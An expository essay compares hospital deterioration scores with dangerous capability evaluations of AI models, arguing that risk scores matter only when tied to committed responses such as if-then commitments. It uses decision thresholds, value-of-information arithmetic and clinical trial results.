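# Risk scores without committed responses in dangerous capability evaluation

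## What a risk score does and what a committed response adds

A risk score is a number or category that indicates how likely or how severe a harm is, for a person, a place or an AI model. Hospitals score patients for their chance of suddenly getting worse. Police forces have scored people and streets for the chance of violence, and the companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. People in all these fields work hard to make the scores accurate, but an organization can measure risk very well without ever having decided what it will do about a high score.

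Suppose two wards in the same hospital use the same score, which a computer calculates from measurements such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure. At two in the morning, a patient's score on the first ward jumps from 3 to 7 and turns orange on the screen. The nurse knows that 7 is high, but the patient has looked poorly all evening and is now asleep, and the only doctor on duty is busy downstairs, so she decides to look again in an hour. On the second ward, another patient's score makes the same jump, and below it is an instruction to phone the doctor on call now, and to call the emergency team if no doctor is at the bedside in 30 minutes. Both nurses have the same information about their patients, but on the second ward somebody decided in advance what staff would do about a 7.

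The second ward's instruction is a committed response, an action that an organization chooses before it knows the result and says it will take if that result appears. The first ward relies on discretion, so whoever receives the result decides what to do after it arrives. Discretion can be reasonable. The first nurse may well be right to wait, because she has watched her patient all evening and the person who wrote the second ward's instruction has not.

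Medical researchers draw a similar distinction. Reilly and Evans call a score "assistive" if it gives the clinician only a probability, and "directive" if it also suggests a test or treatment. The review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adopts their terms. Assistive scores rest on the assumption that accurate predictions will lead to better decisions, which hospital trials have since tested. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, see drawbacks to both types, because a bare probability takes a physician more mental effort to use, while a recommendation leaves less room for clinical judgment. Even a directive score is weaker than a committed response, because a physician can ignore the recommendation without anyone finding out.

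### From measurement to action

For a score to change anything, somebody has to take the measurement, compare it with a threshold (the level at which something is supposed to change), decide what to do, and do it. Any of these steps can fail.

A more accurate score corrects errors of measurement but not the other failures that can prevent an effective response. Measurements can be wrong or missing, as when a nurse skips a round of observations or a tester prompts an AI model clumsily and misses an ability that better prompting would have brought out. The threshold may be worded so loosely that two honest people disagree about whether a patient or a model has reached it. The result may go to someone who has no authority to act, or who has a reason to wait. The action itself can also fail because the doctor does not come, the treatment does not work, or the engineers have not yet built the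 protection the plan called for.

A trigger occurs when a score reaches its threshold, or when an organization declares that the threshold may have been reached. Such declarations matter a good deal for AI because tests are often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers made declarations of roughly this kind in 2025. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on the report.

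Once a scheme has triggers, one can measure its response rate, which is the share of triggers after which somebody took the intended action. This is the most direct check on whether the scheme works as written, but it is easy to leave out. NSW Health's *Recognition and management of patients who are deteriorating* (2025), the policy for public hospitals in the Australian state of New South Wales, lists the percentage of top-level triggers that staff escalated as an optional measure. The two mandatory measures are the rates of emergency calls and of cardiac arrests. A hospital could report both and still not know how many triggers led to no call.

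### Dangerous capability evaluations

In AI, the measurement is usually a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or break into secured computers. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the early case for these tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A general-purpose model's abilities emerge in training, often without the developer foreseeing them, so the developer has to look for the harmful ones. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish these tests from tests of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully.

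The ideal test of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons would be a controlled experiment. Determined people with no relevant expertise would get some basic equipment and the model, a control group would get everything except the model, and testers would see who succeeded in making a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a range of these, from cheap tests, in which testers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, to expensive ones, in which volunteers carry out comparable laboratory work on a harmless stand-in. The cheap tests were the most common when Karnofsky wrote.

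The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably cannot do the real task, while a model that passes may or may not be able to. The developer can carry on after a low score, but after a high one somebody has to decide what to do about a worrying and unclear result. Low scores have also become rarer. Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a nonprofit that designs such evaluations, warned in the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that it was getting harder to argue, for almost any danger, that a model was not capable of it.

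Shevlane and colleagues describe a workflow in which test results feed a risk assessment, which then "inform[s] (or bind[s])" decisions about training, release and security. An assessment that only informs a decision, rather than binding it, leaves the company free to do anything afterwards, including nothing. They also list things a developer might do about a worrying result before or during training: study the cause, change the training method, or train a smaller model instead. These options are sensible, but none is tied to a particular result.

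### The if-then commitment

An if-then commitment makes that tie. In Karnofsky's formulation, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay release or further development until they are. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, limiting who has access, monitoring use, or protecting its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) used the phrase slightly earlier, when it urged the major companies to publish "if-then" commitments, detailed and open to independent scrutiny, as a bridge until regulation was complete.

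Karnofsky works through the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes roughly define this person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance as above, for instance, 10 percent. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person trying to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it. Because tests cannot identify exactly when a model gains this capability, he suggests a buffer, with the safeguards required once results show a model getting close.

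The promise to delay is the most important part of the commitment, because an AI company may be promising a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. A hospital that promises a doctor within half an hour already employs doctors, whereas Karnofsky acknowledges that making models reliably refuse harmful requests was an unsolved problem with no date for a solution. Without the promise to delay, a company whose safeguards are late has committed only to keep trying.

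Karnofsky sees two main attractions in such a commitment. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them never can both sign it, because if the doubters are right, they will have to do little more than the testing. It also gives a developer a deadline for its safeguards, based on when it expects the capability to arrive. Painter reports having seen managers hire more people for security work once they realized that it could one day hold up their next model. Neither man is disinterested. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and Painter's organization, METR, advises companies on writing these policies.

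Karnofsky sees limits to these commitments. He expects voluntary promises to give way in the long run to large commercial opportunities, and wants regulation to replace them. He also thinks commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than any plan. He accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause that lets a company relax its own commitment, usually because a competitor has not made the same one.

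### A five-part test

A reader can tell whether a policy document contains a committed response, or only sounds as if it does, by asking five questions: what result triggers action, what that action is, who must take it, by when, and what happens if nobody does.

The sentence "we will take appropriate measures" is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify who must act, what they must do, or by when. Allowah's *BTF Clinical Emergency Response System Poster* (2023), which relies on the statewide system of color-coded observation charts in New South Wales, specifies all three. When a child's readings enter the yellow zone, it requires the nurse in charge to contact the doctor on call within 30 minutes. If the nurse cannot reach the doctor in that time, the nurse must activate a rapid response, the hospital's emergency call.

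| Question | "We will take appropriate measures" | Allowah's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What result counts? | Not stated | A reading in the yellow zone |
| What action follows? | "Measures" | Contact the doctor on call |
| Who must take it? | "We" | The nurse in charge |
| By when? | Not stated | Within 30 minutes |
| What happens if nobody does? | Not stated | The nurse activates a rapid response |

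Nobody could show that an organization had broken the first sentence. In real documents, the surrounding text sometimes makes the phrase somewhat more specific. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires companies that do not find a model's risks acceptable to take "appropriate measures" before proceeding. This sets a condition and a rough deadline but doesn't specify the measures.

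Policy writers tend to specify what should be done but neglect who should do it and when. *How actionable are staff behaviours specified in policy documents?* (Smith, Sekhon and colleagues, 2019) analysed each statement in a British national guideline and local hospital policies on deteriorating patients. The action was clear in 94 percent of the statements, the timing in 37 percent, and the person who had to act in 33 percent. The paper suggests that clearer wording would reduce some of the delay at the bedside, which is a reasonable guess, but the study examined only the documents and did not test it.

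Karnofsky's example covers most of the questions well. It describes the result, states what the safeguards must achieve, sets the deadline at release or storage, and specifies that on failure the developer does not release or keep the model. It is weakest on who must act, because "the developer" is a company with thousands of employees, and a particular person has to read the test results and order the stop.

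A rule can be complete enough to pass the test and still prescribe the wrong response. Thirty minutes, for example, may be too long for some children. The test also allows judgment, as in NSW Health's general policy, which specifies who exercises it and requires either a record or an expiry date. After a yellow-zone reading, staff must consult the nurse in charge or a supervisor about whether to call for a review, and record the decision. After a red-zone reading, they must make the emergency call. A senior clinician can adjust the thresholds for a patient whose treatment needs time to work, but the adjustment lapses after 12 hours at most.

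### What carries over from hospitals and police

Hospitals and police forces make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so researchers can count how often a high score led to any response. Sometimes they can also run trials that randomly assign who works with the score. Kappen and colleagues randomized 79 physicians, who treated more than 12,000 surgical patients within two years. Researchers can't study AI companies on that scale. A company faces the decision only when it has a major new model to train or release, and no company will withhold safeguards from half of its dangerous models as an experiment. If a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, a year without one is little evidence of whether the company chose well.

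AI companies also set their own thresholds, whereas a ward nurse follows a chart that someone else drew up. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out a company's capability thresholds, evaluations and safeguards, but it leaves them to define the thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's own judgment that a risk is acceptable. They add that these frameworks seldom state a risk threshold as an explicit number, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

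Responses also differ in who bears the burden. When a nurse calls a doctor, the call takes some of the doctor's time, but the patient may benefit and no rival hospital gains an advantage. When police act on a score, they can harm a person who has done nothing wrong. An AI company that holds back a model bears much of the loss itself while its competitors keep selling theirs. Unlike the nurse, it therefore has a motive to interpret a borderline result in the model's favor.

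The size of an effect in a hospital trial therefore cannot be applied to an AI company. The trials may still offer evidence about how people at an AI company would behave when they receive a worrying score and nobody has told them what to do about it. The pressures on an AI company are, if anything, stronger than those on a hospital ward, so it is reasonable to check a safety framework for weaknesses found in hospitals. Successes in hospitals are a weaker guide, because the hospitals already had doctors on call and were not under pressure from competitors.

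## Checking whether any result would change what is done

Even a perfectly accurate risk score cannot help the people who receive it if they would do the same thing whatever the result. Checking for this before the score is built takes a few lines of arithmetic and rough estimates of how common the harm is and of the burden and benefit of responding.

### The value of information

The value of information is the gain a person can expect from learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Schlaifer from 1959 for one common measure, the expected gain in money. For a test, this is the average payoff from taking the best action after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, minus the average payoff from the action that looks best now.

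If a test costs nothing, the expected value of acting after seeing its result is never lower than that of acting without it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and Skyrms goes through it in *The Value of Knowledge*. Intuitively, someone who learns a result can always ignore it and do what they were going to do anyway. The two values are equal if every result leads to the same action, or if the person already knows what the result will be.

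*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, advises ordering a test only when its result could change what they do for the patient. A man with typical angina, which is chest pain closely linked to exertion, has about a 90 percent chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98 percent, and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76 percent, so they would treat him after either result. The test provides information about his heart, but it has no value for deciding whether to start treatment. The primer adds that a result that changes the treatment is still useless if the patient does no better for it.

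Good's proof assumes that decision makers know they will respond well to whatever they learn. Skyrms illustrates the assumption with a compulsive loser, who understands the result and then chooses the worst action available. Most individuals can be fairly sure they are not like this, but an organization has less reason for confidence, because the people who run a test are often not the people who must act on its result. Committing to a response in advance gives the organization some grounds for assuming that it will respond well.

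### The probability at which to act

For a result to matter, there must be some probability at which the best action changes. Suppose a patient has a probability p of deteriorating. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who would have deteriorated, and H the harm of acting on one who would have been fine, including the doctor's wasted time. On average, acting does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

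which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace this formula to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two further thresholds for cases where a test is available. Below the lower threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the physician should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, and the width of that range depends on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment.

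Only the ratio of H to B matters, and people can often state it when asked the right way. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10 percent, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another doctor could reasonably choose a different number. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients.

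The threshold also depends on how well the response works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes a stroke or serious bleed in 1 percent of the people who take it. If all these events are equally bad, the drug's benefits equal its harms for a patient with a 10 percent risk of a heart attack. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, they would be equal at a 5 percent risk. So no one can calculate the threshold until the response has been chosen. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40 percent doesn't help someone who can't tell whether 40 percent is high or low.

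Designers of risk scores can misapply the formula because their scores often predict the harm itself instead of a disease that may lead to it. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how large the error can be, using a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Another clot occurred in 7.1 percent of patients on placebo and 1.3 percent of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81 percent. They assume that the drug adds a 4.8 percent risk of bleeding and that a bleed is as bad as a clot. They then divide 4.8 by 0.81 and conclude that the drug is worth giving when the risk of another clot exceeds 5.9 percent. Someone who also includes the 7.1 percent risk in the drug's benefit counts that risk twice and gets a threshold of 83 percent, so almost no patient would receive the drug. For a patient who considers a clot 22 times as bad as a bleed, the correct threshold falls to 0.3 percent.

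### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin used the action threshold to judge prediction models by the decisions they lead to. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), they objected that the usual measures of accuracy ignore clinical consequences. Suppose someone divides all a model's predicted risks by 10. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so a measure that depends only on ranking does not change. But a man whose risk is 40 percent is now told it is 4 percent, and he turns down a biopsy he needs.

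Their alternative measure is net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × H/B) ÷ number of patients.

A true positive is a flagged patient who has the problem, and a false positive is a flagged patient who does not. H/B converts needless actions into the same units as useful ones. At the 10 percent threshold, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of acting on everybody and that of acting on nobody, since neither requires a model. Because people disagree about the threshold, Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit across a range of thresholds, which gives the decision curve.

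Researchers in some fields still seldom check whether any result would change what is done. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that such analyses were still uncommon, and that for most published models there was no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate. A score flags 40 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 80 percent. It also flags 95 patients who would have been fine. Staff act on 30 percent of flags, so they reach 12 of the 40 true cases. Acting prevents harm in a quarter of those 12, or 3 patients. The 30 percent is invented for the example, and a real hospital would have to measure its own response rate.

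The hospital has money for one improvement. It could buy a better score, or it could get staff to respond to the flags it already has.

| Scheme | True cases flagged | Response rate | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current score and response | 40 | 30% | 3 |
| Sensitivity raised to 95% | 47.5 | 30% | About 3.6 |
| Every true case flagged | 50 | 30% | 3.75 |
| Current score, full response | 40 | 100% | 10 |

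Even with a score that missed nobody, the hospital would avert less than one extra harm. It could achieve the same gain by raising its response rate from 30 to 37.5 percent. The number of harms averted equals the number of true cases multiplied by the sensitivity, the response rate and the effectiveness of the response, so the hospital has most to gain from improving whichever of the last three is furthest below its maximum.

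The net benefit formula counts every flag as an action, so it hides this problem unless someone corrects for it. At a threshold of 10 percent, the current score has a net benefit equivalent to finding 29.4 true cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms (40 true cases minus a ninth of the 95 false alarms). If staff act on only 30 percent of flags, the figure drops to 8.8. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) provides formulas for a similar correction when capacity is short, as when a model recommends intensive care and only three beds are free. It calls the result the realized net benefit, which a hospital can calculate before using the model in patient care.

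Answering every flag would require 135 responses instead of about 40, which is 13 or 14 extra responses for each extra harm averted. The example also assumes that staff choose which flags to answer at random. If experienced nurses can tell which flagged patients are getting worse, they will reach more than 12 true cases, and requiring them to answer every flag will avert fewer additional harms. With perfect judgment, they could avert all 10 harms by answering 40 flags. A hospital should therefore find out the response rate among patients who went on to deteriorate, as well as the rate across all flags.

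Accuracy and response can also affect each other. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of medical AI studies, reports that frequent false alerts erode clinicians' trust. A score with fewer false flags might therefore also raise the response rate and do more good than the table suggests. The review also found that the tools with clinical benefit linked their output to a specific action that staff could take immediately.

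Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study a related choice in public services, where an agency trying to find the people in greatest need can either improve its predictions or screen more people. In their model, screening more people usually helps more than a comparable improvement in prediction, except when the predictor explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most current systems explain about 20 percent, well within the range where screening more people helps more. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern. Differences in cost between the two improvements can reverse the choice. The model also assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, which is plausible for unemployment assistance but less so for alerts that wake a doctor at night.

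Something similar may happen when companies evaluate AI products. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received evaluation findings every two weeks for five months and changed its production system three times in that period. The paper takes this as a sign that the firm lacked repairs more than information, but concedes that saving up changes for a few large updates would produce the same record.

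### A single model release

A company deciding whether to release an AI model does not have 1,000 similar releases to count. It can use the same formula, but it has to use judgments where the hospital uses frequencies. H becomes the loss from delaying a safe model, and B becomes the harm avoided by delaying an unsafe one.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. It should allow release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of just under 1 percent. If it initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a clean set of tests has to lower those odds by a factor of at least 100 to justify release.

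The number of tests this takes depends on how often an unsafe model would produce the harm. The paper calculates that a clean result needs at least 915 tests if the harm rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. It describes 915 tests as comfortably within reach of existing practice and 92,097 as out of reach.

A company can therefore know before testing that its tests alone cannot justify release. For example, if it can run only 1,000 tests and is worried about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, it will not meet the regulator's standard even if the harm never occurs in testing. The tests then have no value for the release decision, because a company that follows the standard will delay whatever they find, unless it has other evidence, and a company that intends to release anyway will do so regardless.

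The numbers in this calculation are easy to skew. Because a company bears the cost of a delay itself, its estimate of the ratio may be well below 100. If it writes the ratio down before testing, outsiders can at least challenge it, and the company cannot quietly revise it after an unwelcome result.

A test result that would never stop a company from releasing a model might still change who gets access to it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks under several conditions of access. By its estimates for June 2026, general access to the most advanced models through an API exceeded the acceptable level of harm, even with strong safeguards, and only use inside the company fell clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked. The paper calls its calculation illustrative and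 puts more weight on its structure, which separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds.

A company that distrusts all of these numbers can do a cruder check. Before the test, the person with authority over the release writes down what they would do after a reassuring result, a worrying one and an unclear one. If the three answers are the same, the test has no value for that decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that similarly includes which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions.

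### Measuring before knowing how to respond

A tester might object that this is too narrow, because people measure risks for many reasons besides deciding whether to release a system. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, list several: learning why systems are becoming more dangerous, predicting new risks, and investigating ways to reduce them. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a test that helps developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent, even though the weakness is not serious enough to block a launch.

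The objection is right, and a value-of-information analysis can account for it. A test that cannot change the release decision may still change what a researcher studies next or how much a company spends on security. Governments and other developers may also take the results as a warning and act, even if the company has no plan of its own. This is part of the case for publishing risk assessments in place of binding promises. *From More to Better* sensibly concludes that each evaluation should have a clear role in some decision, even if it is not the release decision.

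There is also a good argument for measuring a danger before anyone knows how to respond to it. Bova and colleagues model tests that detect danger at different levels, with sensitivity that can vary by level. The chance of noticing that an AI model has crossed a threshold depends on the tests covering the range between the threshold and the AI model's true level. If their sensitivity is 1 per unit of danger, and the AI model is one unit past the threshold, the chance of detection is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent. If nobody has built tests for that range, the chance is zero, however far past the threshold the AI model is. A company that waits for a finished response plan before it builds its tests may therefore have a plan but no test to trigger it. This analysis shows how late testing hurts detection, but it leaves out the other aims that Bova and colleagues list, so it can't be used to judge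 how much those aims are worth.

Measurement can take resources and cause harm, and Good's proof covers only information that can be gathered without either. Shevlane and colleagues warn that developers who see a competitor's results may realize they are falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. As one precaution, they suggest reporting only that a model has passed a high threshold. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing what an evaluation reveals against the burden of running it, but finds that no single metric captures how informative an evaluation is. Whether to run a test that mainly serves to inform people remains a matter of judgment.

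A hospital could reasonably run a new score for six months without showing it to the nurses. It would learn that the score produces 135 flags per 1,000 patients and that 40 of them are real, which it needs to know before it can promise to send a doctor for each flag. The score protects no patients until the hospital chooses a response, so the hospital should decide at the start who will read those figures and on what date they will make that choice.

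## Hospital risk scores with and without a prescribed action

The easiest way for a hospital to use a working risk score is to display it and let staff decide what to do. Researchers have tested this in several randomized trials. Other studies followed hospitals that attached an instruction to the score or assigned particular nurses to respond to it. Most scores shown alone changed very little, and the best-known programs with an assigned response did better. But there are exceptions in both groups, and the studies with the most impressive responses tend to have weaker designs.

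### Scores shown without instructions

The REVEAL-HF trial gave clinicians at Yale New Haven Health an estimate of each heart failure patient's risk of dying within a year. The researchers randomly assigned 3,124 adults in hospital either to have the estimate appear in their electronic record or to receive usual care. Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022) reported that 38.9 percent of the patients with the estimate died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3 percent of the others. Clinicians prescribed heart failure drugs, implanted defibrillators and referred patients to palliative care at similar rates in both groups.

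Tariq Ahmad, the cardiologist who led the trial, concluded that clinicians do not know what to do with a bare risk estimate and need recommendations tied to it. He may be right, but the trial could not test this because no group received recommendations. Many clinicians may have ignored the alert, as Ahmad acknowledged at a conference covered by The Hospitalist. They may also have had little to change. Only 23 percent of the patients had a weakly pumping heart (an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less), and defibrillators and several standard drugs mainly help those patients. Still, patients at higher predicted risk tended to receive the drugs less often, and the alert did not narrow that gap.

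Physicians in a Dutch emergency department made even less use of a more accurate score. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 1,303 patients to care with or without a machine-learning score for their risk of dying within 31 days. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, the score's accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the physicians' intuition. About half the scores differed from what the physician had expected. Yet physicians changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose scores they saw, and 45 patients died in each group. The physicians saw the score only after completing their assessment and drafting a plan, which may have made them reluctant to start again.

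A score can also identify patients who may need less care. At four New York hospitals in 2020, a green label marked COVID-19 patients who were unlikely to get worse over the next four days, so that doctors might send them home sooner. Major, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge*, studied 1,010 patients who received a green label, which was hidden from doctors for half of them. The median stay after the first green score was 3.18 days when doctors could see the label and 3.23 days when they could not. The score was safe, but few doctors seem to have used it. Of 22 hospital physicians at one site who regularly treated COVID-19 patients, only five had added it to their patient lists.

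Major and colleagues acknowledge that they promoted the tool too broadly and never specified who was responsible for reviewing green patients and arguing for their discharge. A committed response is meant to fill that gap, but it might not have been enough. Some nursing homes refused patients until they tested negative, and about half of the patients had a main diagnosis other than COVID-19, so a low risk from the virus was little help in deciding when to discharge them.

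Staff on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia got more guidance. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed each patient's changing risk of an emergency, updated every 15 minutes. Every two months, the researchers randomly chose which groups of rooms would have the display. Under the protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (2021), a nurse should assess any patient whose score rose by 2 or more within three hours, and should "consider" alerting the resident or nurse practitioner. Research coordinators joined the ward rounds to explain the scores. By the five-part test, the guideline specified which result called for a response and who should respond, but it made alerting the resident or nurse practitioner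 optional, set no deadline and had no provision for a nurse who failed to act.

Across 10,422 visits, the display made no difference to how long patients went without a serious event such as a cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care. The scores did carry information, since patients with a large spike stayed in hospital for 6.8 days on average, compared with 3.4 for other patients. However, Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that clinicians moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds with displays and tended to move sicker patients toward them, which suggests that staff found the displays useful. The analysis dropped patients once they moved, so it may have lost some of the patients who could have benefited most.

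### Displays that appear to have saved lives

A larger trial, however, suggests that a score without instructions can be useful. The CONCERN system estimates risk from the behavior of nurses, who check a patient more often and write more notes when they are worried. It shows every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team a green, yellow or red icon. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to use CONCERN or not, and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays. The hospitals kept their existing policies on deteriorating patients, so the icon came with no new instruction.

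Patients on units with the icon were about 36 percent less likely to die at any given point in their stay. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55 percent with the icon and 0.95 percent without, or about one death averted for every 250 patients. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, which suggests that staff were acting on the icon. The analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so it did not count deaths that followed sepsis or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. The difference in total deaths could therefore be larger or smaller.

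Two other randomized trials had similar results. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), researchers sent physicians warnings about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome. The Virginia team's protocol cites an earlier trial in more than 3,000 very small newborns, in which displaying a risk score based on heart rate cut deaths by 20 percent.

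One possible explanation is that staff in these trials already knew what to do. A nurse who sees a red icon beside a patient on the ward can follow existing hospital policy and call a doctor or the emergency team. No hospital has a similar team to call when a patient has a 40 percent chance of dying within the year. On this view, CONCERN relied on a prescribed action that was already in place. This does not explain why the display on the Virginia heart ward had no detectable effect, since that ward also had an emergency team.

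### Alerts that prompt care

A prompt for action does not help much if the action does not work. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, often goes unnoticed because it causes no symptoms. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition in six hospitals to an alert or usual care. The alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record, and it linked to a ready-made set of orders for blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans.

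Clinicians responded slightly to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 percent of patients with alerts, compared with 34.8 percent of the others, and recorded the diagnosis in 70 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent. But the patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of those with alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9 percent under usual care. Wilson and colleagues point out that the condition has no proven remedy. In the calculation of harms averted, the effectiveness of the response was therefore close to zero, and a higher response rate could achieve very little.

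The alert may even have done harm at some hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6 percent of those without. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and the finding rests on 92 deaths, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the cause is unknown, because the measured changes in care did not appear to explain the deaths. The researchers had left fluids out of the ready-made orders to keep the risk low, but clinicians gave more fluids anyway, so designing the alert did not give the researchers full control over how people responded to it.

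The kidney alert's small effect on care is typical of computer prompts. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials of on-screen tools that recommend specific care to physicians, such as a drug, test or vaccine. On average, the tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that also reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 points.

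Results varied widely around the average. In a quarter of the trials, the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by at least 10 percentage points, and in one trial it rose by 62. Tools did better by 4.8 points if they required physicians to acknowledge the recommendation and give a reason for not following it, and by 4.4 points if physicians could carry out the action within the tool. Both features make it harder to do nothing by default. The 4.8 and 4.4 point differences come from comparing trials one feature at a time, so other differences between the trials might explain them, and Kwan and colleagues say it is still unclear under what conditions these tools produce large improvements.

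Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is better suited to an alert because early treatment helps and doctors know what to give. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68 percent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, versus about 60 percent under standard care.

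### Scores with someone assigned to respond

Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in Northern California, assigned specific people to respond to its risk score. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or unexpectedly needing intensive care in the next 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8 percent, a specially trained remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, a role filled day and night by someone with no regular patients. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician, while the remote nurse keeps checking that staff follow the program's standards.

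The program specifies who must look at the patient and in what order, but it does not prescribe treatment. The physician can move the patient to intensive care, arrange an urgent palliative consultation, or do neither. Ward staff never see the score, so they don't have to deal with the alarms.

Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold, 15,487 while the program was running and 28,462 before it started. After adjustment for patient differences, deaths within 30 days were 16 percent lower with the program. Escobar estimates that it prevented about 520 deaths a year, although the score caught only 49 percent of the patients who deteriorated.

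This was not a randomized trial. The study's 19 hospitals started the program one after another, and practical considerations decided the order for 16 of them. Escobar adjusted for trends over time but could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture had reduced deaths. Escobar also found no consistent changes in monitoring or treatment that would explain the improvement, though such changes would be expected if the response had saved lives. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold, which counts against a general improvement in care, but these patients were less ill and had less to gain.

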